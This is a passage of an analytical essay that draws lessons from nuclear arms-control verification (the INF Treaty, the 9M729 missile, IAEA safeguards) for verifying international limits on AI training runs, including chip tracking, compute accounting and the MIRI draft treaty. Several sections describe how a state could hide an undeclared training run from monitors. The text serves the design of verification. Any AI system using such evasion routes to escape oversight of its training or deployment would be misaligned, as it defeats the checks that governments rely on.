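The response was again diplomatic. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) describes a process in which the United States, Britain and Russia tried to bring Russia into full compliance. Experts visited some sites, but the process broke down in the mid-1990s without opening Russia's main military laboratories.

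### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

American intelligence officials did not explain the accusation in detail until 2018. They said that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. They said it had then tested the missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test could look lawful on its own, so proving the violation required showing that both used the same missile.

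The United States kept most of its evidence against the Russian missile secret. Russia denied the charge, said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with launchers in Romania. The treaty's own inspections had ended in 2001, so no neutral or joint body could settle the matter. NATO's members did not collectively endorse the American finding until December 2018. By then, the United States had restricted exports to two Russian companies linked to the missile. It left the treaty in August 2019, and Russia kept the missile.

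*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports no known major failures in the strongest monitoring systems that states have widely used for nuclear arms control. Those systems caught the few known attempts at serious violation, including the development of a banned type of missile. This record is encouraging about detection, though it would not include violations that stayed secret. It also does not cover what happened after detection. The INF Treaty collapsed even though American intelligence had found the missile.

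### Why the radar was easier to prove

The radar was large, fixed and slow to build, and it was a violation mainly because of its location, so a photograph supplied most of the proof. The biological programme used the same fermenters, staff and buildings as lawful medicine, so outsiders needed a witness who knew the work's purpose.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this contrast more generally by classifying 24 military technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability, used here in a narrower sense than above, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is poor, and a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high.

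| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects for a treaty, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | States limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence, as with warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Close inspection is necessary but tolerable, as with nuclear materials | A "dead zone" in which treaties mostly fail, as with modern biotechnology and cyber weapons |

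Five technologies in Vaynman and Volpe's data fall in the dead zone, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the only treaty reached on any of them. They treat it as support for their theory because it had such serious verification problems. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since one plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, but the technology is isolated from most other industry. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not expect an inspection to expose the rest of their defences.

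A technology can also move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, and civilian rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Washington stopped demanding inspections, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to the change in the rockets. An earlier paper by Vaynman and Andrew Coe attributes the agreement that followed to better satellites. Both changes happened in the same decade, so their effects are hard to separate in this case.

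The 9M729 fits this scheme poorly. It was clearly a military product, but it resembled permitted Russian missiles, and the deciding fact was its range, which a photograph can't show. A breach can therefore be ambiguous even for a specialised military technology, if the rule depends on something that observers have to infer.

### Inspections that give secrets away

If outside evidence is ambiguous, the natural remedy is an inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections often fail because they reveal too much. Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Suppose first that the watching state relies on its own spies and satellites. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement holds if

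[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period, and success is worth W. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the cheater's benefit from the agreement. The cheater loses S if the effort succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, or if the effort fails but the other side detects it, with probability τ.

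The less a state gains from a treaty, the better the other side's monitoring has to be. If λ is 0.1, W is 100 and k is 2, the other side has to detect at least a third of failed efforts when the agreement is worth 20 to the potential cheat, and at least about 78% when it is worth only 10.

Inspections raise τ, but they may also help the inspecting side win a war. If one visit reveals both compliance and a base's weak points, there may be no level of access that satisfies both sides, because enough access to deter cheating could also encourage an attack.

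Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that guarded him. That office was also responsible for concealing weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to organise Saddam's overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was mainly protecting the regime.

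Other scholars doubt that any inspections could have proved that Iraq had stopped. Coe and Vaynman answer that American investigators established this after the 2003 invasion, at modest cost. But by then the regime that had resisted inspections no longer existed. Either way, the case weakens the American assumption of the 1970s that a guilty state would refuse inspection and an innocent one would not. A refusal is better evidence of cheating if the inspection would have exposed little besides the cheating itself.

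Negotiators can sometimes avoid the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty. Soviet leaders rejected the proposal, and American officials then realised they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring of one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

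In the model, an observer may miss cheating but never wrongly reports it. That leaves out false alarms, the problem that dominated the quarrel over Soviet test yields. If false alarms are possible, more monitoring could also produce more mistaken accusations, unless it produced better evidence as well as more of it.

The accuser also has secrets to protect. Publishing intelligence on Russia's 9M729 missile might have persuaded allies sooner, but it could also have revealed how the United States tracked such missiles and helped Russia hide the next one.

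### What follows detection

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked in a 1961 article what would happen after detection. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) that the risk of getting caught deters a state only if it fears the consequences will outweigh its gains. A cheating state might discourage a response, work around it or absorb it.

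As Roberts explains, Iklé distinguished two military responses to a violation. A restorative response returns both sides to the position they would have held without the treaty, while a punitive response leaves the violator worse off than it would have been without the treaty. Iklé expected restoration alone to deter poorly, because a violator who is caught loses nothing compared with having no treaty ("heads you lose, tails we're even").

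The deterrence condition from the previous section shows the weakness. Restoration takes away only the gain, so the penalty F equals G. Even without false alarms, cheating still pays if

H < (1 − p)G.

Suppose the other side catches 80% of violations and responds only by cancelling the advantage gained. A state will then cheat whenever the burden of hiding a violation is less than a fifth of that advantage. The end of the INF Treaty was close to this kind of response. The United States regained the freedom to build the ground-launched intermediate-range missiles the treaty had banned and tested one within weeks, while Russia kept those it had.

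Punitive measures deter better but hurt the punisher more. Unlike a regulator that imposes a fine, a state that answers cheating with a military build-up pays for the weapons and risks an arms race. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice". He also doubted that governments could sustain economic sanctions or that the public would stay angry for long. A violator who knows this will discount the threat of punishment, even when the evidence of cheating is strong.

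The Krasnoyarsk radar dispute suggests that withholding something the violator wants is an easier way to punish cheating. Washington also gave up some benefits by refusing to conclude the next treaty, but it needed no new weapons. It is hard to tell how much the refusal contributed, since the Soviet government was changing its foreign policy in many other ways at the same time.

Treaties with many members also raise the question of who will punish a violation. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's, because the violations did not threaten them. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

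Potential partners also have to believe the accuser. In the early 1980s the United States alleged that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxic weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many friendly governments were unconvinced, and Roberts thinks the episode damaged American credibility in later cases. He adds that governments that would rather not impose penalties can use doubts about the evidence as an excuse. An accusation based on weak evidence can therefore make later violations harder to punish, even when the evidence for them is good.

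### Cheating large enough to matter

The American standard for an "effectively verifiable" treaty allows verification to miss minor cheating as long as it catches militarily significant violations in time. One nuclear test at 160 kilotons would have broken the 1974 limit without giving Moscow a useful advantage. A new inland radar mattered more, because large radars were among the slowest parts of a missile defence to build. Catching one during construction gave Washington years to respond.

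The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, puts numbers on this idea. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. Its timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of that amount.

| Material | Significant quantity | Standard timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
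| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The deadlines are longer for spent fuel and low-enriched uranium because a state would need more time to turn them into a weapon. The quantities are smaller for plutonium and highly enriched uranium because a bomb needs little of either. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA's figure includes an allowance for losses in manufacturing.

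The goals are partly compromises. The agency estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, much less than the one-month goal. In a very large plant, a significant quantity can also be smaller than the measurement error. If a plant processed 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its accounts were accurate to 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore add cameras and seals, which detect diversion without measuring the plutonium.

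These goals also don't cover plants that the agency doesn't know about. Baker reports that the IAEA's original system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system considerably because Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has studied how governments choose such numbers. According to Daley's summary of her history of nuclear verification, the limits of instruments and what evasion would require narrow the range of reasonable answers, and politics then determines what counts as "adequate". Opponents of a test ban could assume that a Soviet cheat would find perfect geology and build a secret cavity without mistakes, then insist that even this remote chance ruled out a ban. Supporters could stress how hard the evasion would be and what Moscow would suffer if caught.

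Coe and Vaynman disagree with accounts that make domestic politics the main obstacle. They argue that hawks can block treaties only because monitoring good enough to satisfy them would expose too many secrets. The 1963 talks lend some support to both views, since Khrushchev complained of espionage and both leaders feared opponents at home. The yield dispute fits Gallagher's account better. The two governments had agreed in 1974 to exchange data that might have settled it, but the treaty went unratified for what the National Academies call political and tactical reasons, so the data was withheld.

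Since small violations can add up, a government that overlooks them as militarily insignificant should at least keep a record.

### Why these problems may reinforce one another in AI

Daley, writing in August 2026, argues that in AI each of these difficulties makes the next one worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Neither country would have to stop training, only to warn the other, and Daley assumes that both value such warnings.

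The loop begins with a fear of espionage. Records of how a laboratory uses its chips could reveal how often it runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are, and how quickly the country could mobilise. Each side therefore limits the records it shares, which makes the other less sure of its compliance. Domestic opponents cite this doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of espionage.

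Advances in AI might make it easier to detect a forbidden training run from power use, satellite images and hiring records, but they would also make it easier to extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Better monitoring could therefore make agreement harder, because a state has to worry about what future systems could infer from the records it hands over today. More efficient training methods could also make the agreed threshold obsolete.

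Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else in a way the inspected state can check. He accepts that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state. He also wants experts trusted by all sides to test claims about evasion under agreed assumptions, so that opponents of a deal cannot invent a new technical objection whenever one is close.

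Each step in Daley's loop has a precedent in nuclear arms control, but the loop as a whole is a conjecture, since no AI treaty exists where it could be observed. The INF Treaty also shows that negotiators can break such a loop. Their sensor at the Soviet factory gate was an early, crude filter, and it helped them resolve a deadlock over access and reach an agreement. However, separating a missile's dimensions from its secrets is much easier than separating a training run's purpose from its secrets.

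AI chips are also hard to place in Vaynman and Volpe's classification. Vaynman and Volpe exclude components such as microprocessors from their data. They expect most of the excluded technologies to be hard to distinguish and widely integrated, and no international agreements limit them. That would put chips in the dead zone. Daley places the large clusters used for frontier training somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because thousands of chips in one place need visible buildings and a great deal of power. Whether the clusters are more like silos or biotechnology may depend on whether dangerous training continues to need so many chips in one place.

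*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 paper from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a Swedish institute for nuclear disarmament, identifies three other differences between weapons and AI (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari). The first is dual use, the overlap between civilian and military applications. An inspector can test for sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, but the inspector of an AI cluster has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. This contrast is somewhat overstated, since chemical plants and uranium enrichment also have lawful uses, but few treaties have required inspectors to make judgements of this kind.

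The second difference is pay. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would be trying to hire the people the inspected companies most want to keep. The third difference is speed, because AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months, while the 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely work. A dispute as long as the one over Soviet nuclear test yields would outlast several generations of models.

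Andersson Sundén and colleagues also examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They report that states have failed to demand special "challenge" inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so no government has to make the accusation. This would remove one political obstacle, but governments would still have to agree on what counts as unusual. A low threshold would also let inspectors learn many secrets from lawful computing runs.

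## An undeclared large training run

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a set number of operations and to let each other monitor those runs. (The agreement Daley imagines includes only the declaration.) A government would break this rule by secretly carrying out a larger run, or by letting a company do so.

Nobody outside the data centre can observe a training run directly, so inspectors have to look for the things it requires, such as chips, electricity and staff. A larger run needs more of these, which makes it easier to find, but inspectors who find a cluster of chips still have to work out what it was running.

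### What a large run leaves behind

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. They need a high-capacity grid connection or their own generators, and almost all the power they use becomes heat that the site must remove.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how easily these traces would reveal sites of different sizes, measured in H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used in AI data centres. They think a site with 100,000 of these chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These are expert judgements that no trial has confirmed. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want governments to halt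 progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

AI chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. A secret project has to buy from this supply chain, divert chips from it or build a replacement. China is building its own supply chain, though, and customs data don't cover chips that stay inside the country.

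The pool of researchers is also small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, and they report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier models. If dozens of them stopped publishing and moved to the same obscure employer, others in the field might notice.

### Converting a threshold into chips and days

To finish a run of C operations in t seconds, a developer needs N chips, where

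N = C / (r × u × t).

Here r is the peak speed of one chip and u is the share of that speed that the run achieves. The example below assumes that:

- every chip is an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, with a peak speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second;
- the run achieves 50% of that speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic;
- the chips work day and night without breaking down;
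- each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling.

Each chip then completes about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 117,000 chip-days, so 1,170 chips could finish it in 100 days.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips to finish in 30 days | Chips to finish in 100 days | Chips to finish in a year | Power for the 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 390 | 117 | 32 | 0.16 MW |
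| 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 1,170 | 320 | 1.6 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 39,000 | 11,700 | 3,200 | 16 MW |

A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP is the kind of project usually assumed to be too big to hide. The hardware alone would cost about $365 million at the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 a chip. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs less than $4 million of hardware and no more power than many ordinary commercial buildings use. Intelligence agencies would probably find the larger site but could easily miss the smaller one, so whether an undeclared run is observable depends heavily on the treaty's threshold.

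A violator can also use fewer chips and wait longer. Stretching the largest run from 100 days to a year cuts the number of chips needed from 11,700 to 3,200, which makes the site harder to find. But it also gives people more time to talk. If a secret project had a 5% chance of leaking each month, its chance of leaking would be about 16% over 100 days and 46% over a year.

These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. An H100 works at half the speed with 16-bit arithmetic, so every chip count would double. Newer chips are faster, so a run would need fewer of them.

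### Three families of verification

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect an unauthorised data centre or training run, and groups them by whose cooperation they require. National technical means need no permission from the suspected country. Access-dependent methods need its consent to inspections, and hardware-dependent methods need an agreement on how manufacturers build chips.

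| Family | Methods | What it can establish | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | That a large undeclared site probably exists | Mostly in use in other fields | Weak on what the chips are doing |
| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | How many chips a site has, and whether records and staff support the declaration | Expertise exists, but inspectors lack agreed standards | The suspected country can refuse or stall |
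| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting | Where chips are, and whether someone has used them in a forbidden way | Needs further research | Existing chips lack the features, and owners may tamper with new ones |

National technical means are best at detecting data-centre construction and chip supply. A satellite can photograph cooling equipment and record heat, and customs records can show a country importing more AI chips than its declared sites need. Energy monitoring is less proven. Under the assumptions above, a site that draws 16 megawatts could power about 11,700 chips, but a factory or a data centre serving lawful customers could draw as much. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

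Whistleblowers can reveal the purpose of the work, which a satellite cannot. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial violations 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who received a total of $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case about its misuse of customers' money. Scher and colleagues recognise that a treaty offering such rewards might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Their draft treaty instead offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation.

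Inspectors inside a data centre can count its chips, match serial numbers to a declared list and look for signs of tampering. These checks show how much computing the site could do, but inspectors need activity logs to learn what it did. Wasil and colleagues think the chips themselves would probably have to keep those logs. Interviews and code reviews at an AI developer can reveal more about the work itself, but a developer can change or hide software quickly. Any of these visits may also expose secrets, a problem that limited many arms inspections.

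Features built into the chips could reduce the need for visits. Nvidia has sold graphics cards whose firmware and drivers detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so chips can detect at least one kind of work. Detecting a forbidden training run is much harder when the owner is a state that has physical control of the chips and a strong reason to tamper with them.

A violator can try to hide the site, disguise its purpose, falsify records or avoid monitored suppliers. No single method counters all of these tactics, so Wasil and colleagues propose combining methods so that each covers gaps in another. The combination helps most when the methods' errors are independent.

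### Accounting for every chip

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Inspectors would locate the chips once, either by declaration and physical count or as they leave the factory, and then continue to monitor them with cameras, visits or on-chip devices.

Inspectors would still have to rule out a forbidden run inside a declared site. One method is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run.

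A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 1 million chip-days available over 100 days. A secret training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 117,000 chip-days, so inspectors have to verify more than 88% of the chip time to rule it out. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they have to verify almost 99%. Ten such data centres that each left 1.2% of their chip time unexplained would together have enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, if they could train jointly.

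Checking the register is harder than doing the sums. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results, but they would need a computer that both governments trusted with their secrets, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a tall order. A simpler option is to limit the connections between chips, which exchange far more data during training than during inference (running a finished model). Operators could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. This needs only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to visit to confirm that nobody had added a cable.

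*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries. But most of the mechanisms it covers need years of research first. One of the quicker ones is a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its computations. Engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues think two to five years is the most relevant estimate for on-chip controls that would withstand a state cheating in secret, and in 2025 they knew of no significant recent progress. A treaty could start before such devices exist, but inspectors would have to be physically present, which is the most intrusive kind of verification.

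### Smaller runs, finished models and new ideas

All of this works best for a large run at one site. Improvements in distributed training let several modest data centres share one run, so that none looks large enough to matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the example of sites with 5,000 chips each and warns that a ban on large runs would push violators towards this approach. Inspectors might then have to watch even fairly small sites.

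Better algorithms have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that takes 11,700 chips today, which agencies can probably find, would take about 430 in three years, which they may well miss. Lowering the threshold every year would keep the same abilities under the rule, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters.

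Inference is even harder to police, because dangerous inference uses chips in the same way as ordinary customers' work and differs only in content. Wasil and colleagues leave the problem to future research. Keeping a model's weights inside one closely watched data centre would help, but only if no other copy exists. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues considered the problem manageable because existing models did not seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. Models have become far more capable since then.

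Research on algorithms may leave almost no physical trace. A few people with ordinary computers can sometimes find a better training method, and their notes look like any other mathematics.

Even a perfect measurement of the computing used to train a model would not show how dangerous the model is. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they use FLOP as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A well-designed model may be dangerous even if its training stays below the threshold, while a model for driving cars may be harmless even if its training exceeds it. Proof that a country ran 10²⁵ operations without declaring them therefore proves that it broke its word, which may justify a penalty, but not that it built anything dangerous.

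### The MIRI team's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues goes well beyond declaration. It aims to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, and sets these limits:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** no training at all, apart from approved exceptions for purposes such as medicine.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** a developer must submit its code and data in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
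- **Below 10²² FLOP:** no approval or monitoring.
- **Further training of models that predate the agreement:** no more than 10²³ FLOP, since nobody can recall the many powerful models already available for download.

The ban would have covered some models of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

On its own, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be very hard to check, because 117 chips can reach it in 100 days. The draft therefore also requires anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

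Under this rule, as under the ownership cap that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors do not have to show what an undeclared cluster was computing. Such clusters are still hard to find, and Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing a limit as low as 16 chips will probably be difficult.

The draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also compare the code for each monitored training run with a list of approved techniques, since an unfamiliar technique could be evidence of forbidden research.

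These restrictions are much harder to verify than the chip rules, as Scher and colleagues largely concede. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort with many researchers and AI chips, but say a smaller effort on a different approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. They call verification of a research ban complex and sensitive, and say it would need continuing effort.

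Their best counterargument is that few people can do this work. That is fairly convincing for frontier language models, since the top companies have about 5,000 researchers. It is weaker for new approaches, which may come from outside that group. Scher and colleagues estimate that 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and that millions more have basic technical knowledge. Lawful and unlawful research can also look alike. For example, the draft encourages work on medical AI, but a cheaper way to train a medical model may also work for a general one.

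Scher and colleagues want the ban anyway, because progress in algorithms would otherwise gradually weaken the chip rules, and a single breakthrough can weaken them suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Inspectors can check compliance with the chip rules, but over time those rules depend on the ban, which inspectors mostly can't check.

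### From a complaint to an air strike

Under the draft, a government that suspects a breach first asks the suspected country for an explanation, due within five days. It can then request a challenge inspection from an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Once the Council agrees, the suspected country has 24 hours to open the site. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Those actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

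The deadlines are short enough to interrupt most large runs. Even a 30-day run would have weeks left when the inspectors arrived if the other side noticed it early and the Council acted quickly.

But the Council acts only by consensus. If Washington or Beijing suspected the other, the accused country could block both the inspection and the finding of a violation. To compensate, the draft lets each country run its own intelligence effort and gives both everything the inspectors learn. In a dispute between these two main parties, each would then judge the other's compliance for itself, much as in the Cold War.

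The draft would let a government bomb a data centre on weaker evidence than a court would require for a fine. Any party may take Protective Actions, which can include force, on "credible evidence" of a violation, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues defend early action by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone and could arrive quickly. They treat force as a last resort outside emergencies, and they require the attacker to state publicly its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and to stop once the danger ends. But their argument does not fit every breach of their own limits. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. One more might be an early step in a dangerous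 programme, but its existence alone would be a poor reason to risk a war between nuclear powers.

The 1998 bombing of Iraq is also an awkward precedent. Scher and colleagues cite it as an example of protective action after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman's account suggests that the obstruction was weak evidence of hidden weapons.

Sanctions require stronger proof than a closer inspection does, partly because other countries have to join in. Wasil and colleagues suggest matching the response to the severity of the breach, so that small-scale chip smuggling would draw a milder response than an illegal training run.

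### Chip access as leverage

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, October 2026) proposes a way to bring China into a slowdown of the kind that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for in frontier development. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

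That argument is about how to reach an agreement. Punishing a breach is a different task, even if Washington uses the same leverage for both. That leverage would most naturally be China's access to advanced chips. A penalty deters a breach only if breaching makes the penalty more likely, so China has to have access to chips while it complies and lose that access when it does not.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a new chip rule took effect on the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The two countries had no agreement on training runs for these controls to enforce. The United States could offer to relax the controls as an incentive to sign one,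 but it could reimpose them as a penalty only after some relaxation.

Every chip sold as a reward adds to the computing power available for a secret run. A later cut-off stops new deliveries but leaves the old chips working. If chips last four years and the country replaces them at a steady rate, a cut-off at the start of a 100-day run would shrink its stock by only about 7% before the run ended. Renting out chips in a monitored data centre would avoid this because the provider could end access the same day, but the new rules restrict that kind of access.

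The size of the loss is also uncertain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, while it built its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, cutting off H200s would do China little immediate harm, but access to better chips might still be very valuable to it.

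A mutual deal also needs a penalty for American breaches, and withholding American chips cannot punish the United States. China might withhold rare-earth minerals, which important industries need and whose export it already restricts. Each government could then withhold something the other wanted, but the losses would fall mostly on companies and workers who had nothing to do with the secret run.

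The six questions from the opening section get different answers depending on how the violator went about the breach:

| | Large run at a secret site | Run hidden in a declared data centre | Banned research by a small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it? | Satellites, suppliers, builders and staff | Inspectors with chip records, and staff | The team itself |
| Can they tell it from lawful conduct? | Yes, if the treaty requires declaration of the site | Only if they can check nearly all chip use | Often not |
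| What does hiding it cost? | Untraced chips and power, and silence from many people | False records that survive checks | Very little |
| Does anyone find it before the damage? | Probably, if they spot the construction | Perhaps, with continuous monitoring | Probably not |
| Can investigators attribute it? | Usually, to the host state | To the operator, less surely to the state | To the researchers, if someone talks |
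| What penalty does the evidence support? | Loss of chip or market access, or sanctions | Closer inspection, then sanctions if the records prove false | Questions and interviews, with domestic penalties if a witness comes forward |

Attribution is harder when the work crosses borders. A company in one country might employ someone in another to operate chips in a third. The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for its own part, so investigators don't have to decide whose project it was.

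### What Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2026

In September, the two governments made plans to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, shortly before the November summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

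Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the rules would apply.

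On the same day, Bessent said more specifically that the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still had to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

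None of these public accounts mentions a limit on training, a duty to declare large runs or a right to inspect them, so an undeclared run would not breach any commitment they describe. The military understanding is clear enough to violate, but an outsider would struggle to detect a violation. If an officer approved an AI-selected target in two seconds without reading anything, the strike would look the same from abroad as one approved after an hour of careful thought. The evidence would be in classified military records, which neither side is likely to show the other.

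The incident channel is easier to check in one respect, because each government knows what messages it has received. But silence, like any missing incident report, could mean either that nothing happened or that an incident went unreported. Even if a hidden incident later became public, the silence would be a breach only if the agreement required a warning, and the public descriptions mention only a means of sending one.

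Talks like these could still lead to a rule on training runs. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions later. The two governments could start by exchanging lists of their largest data centres. Their intelligence services probably already know where most of these are, so each government could check the other's list without sending inspectors.

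## Departing from a published safety framework

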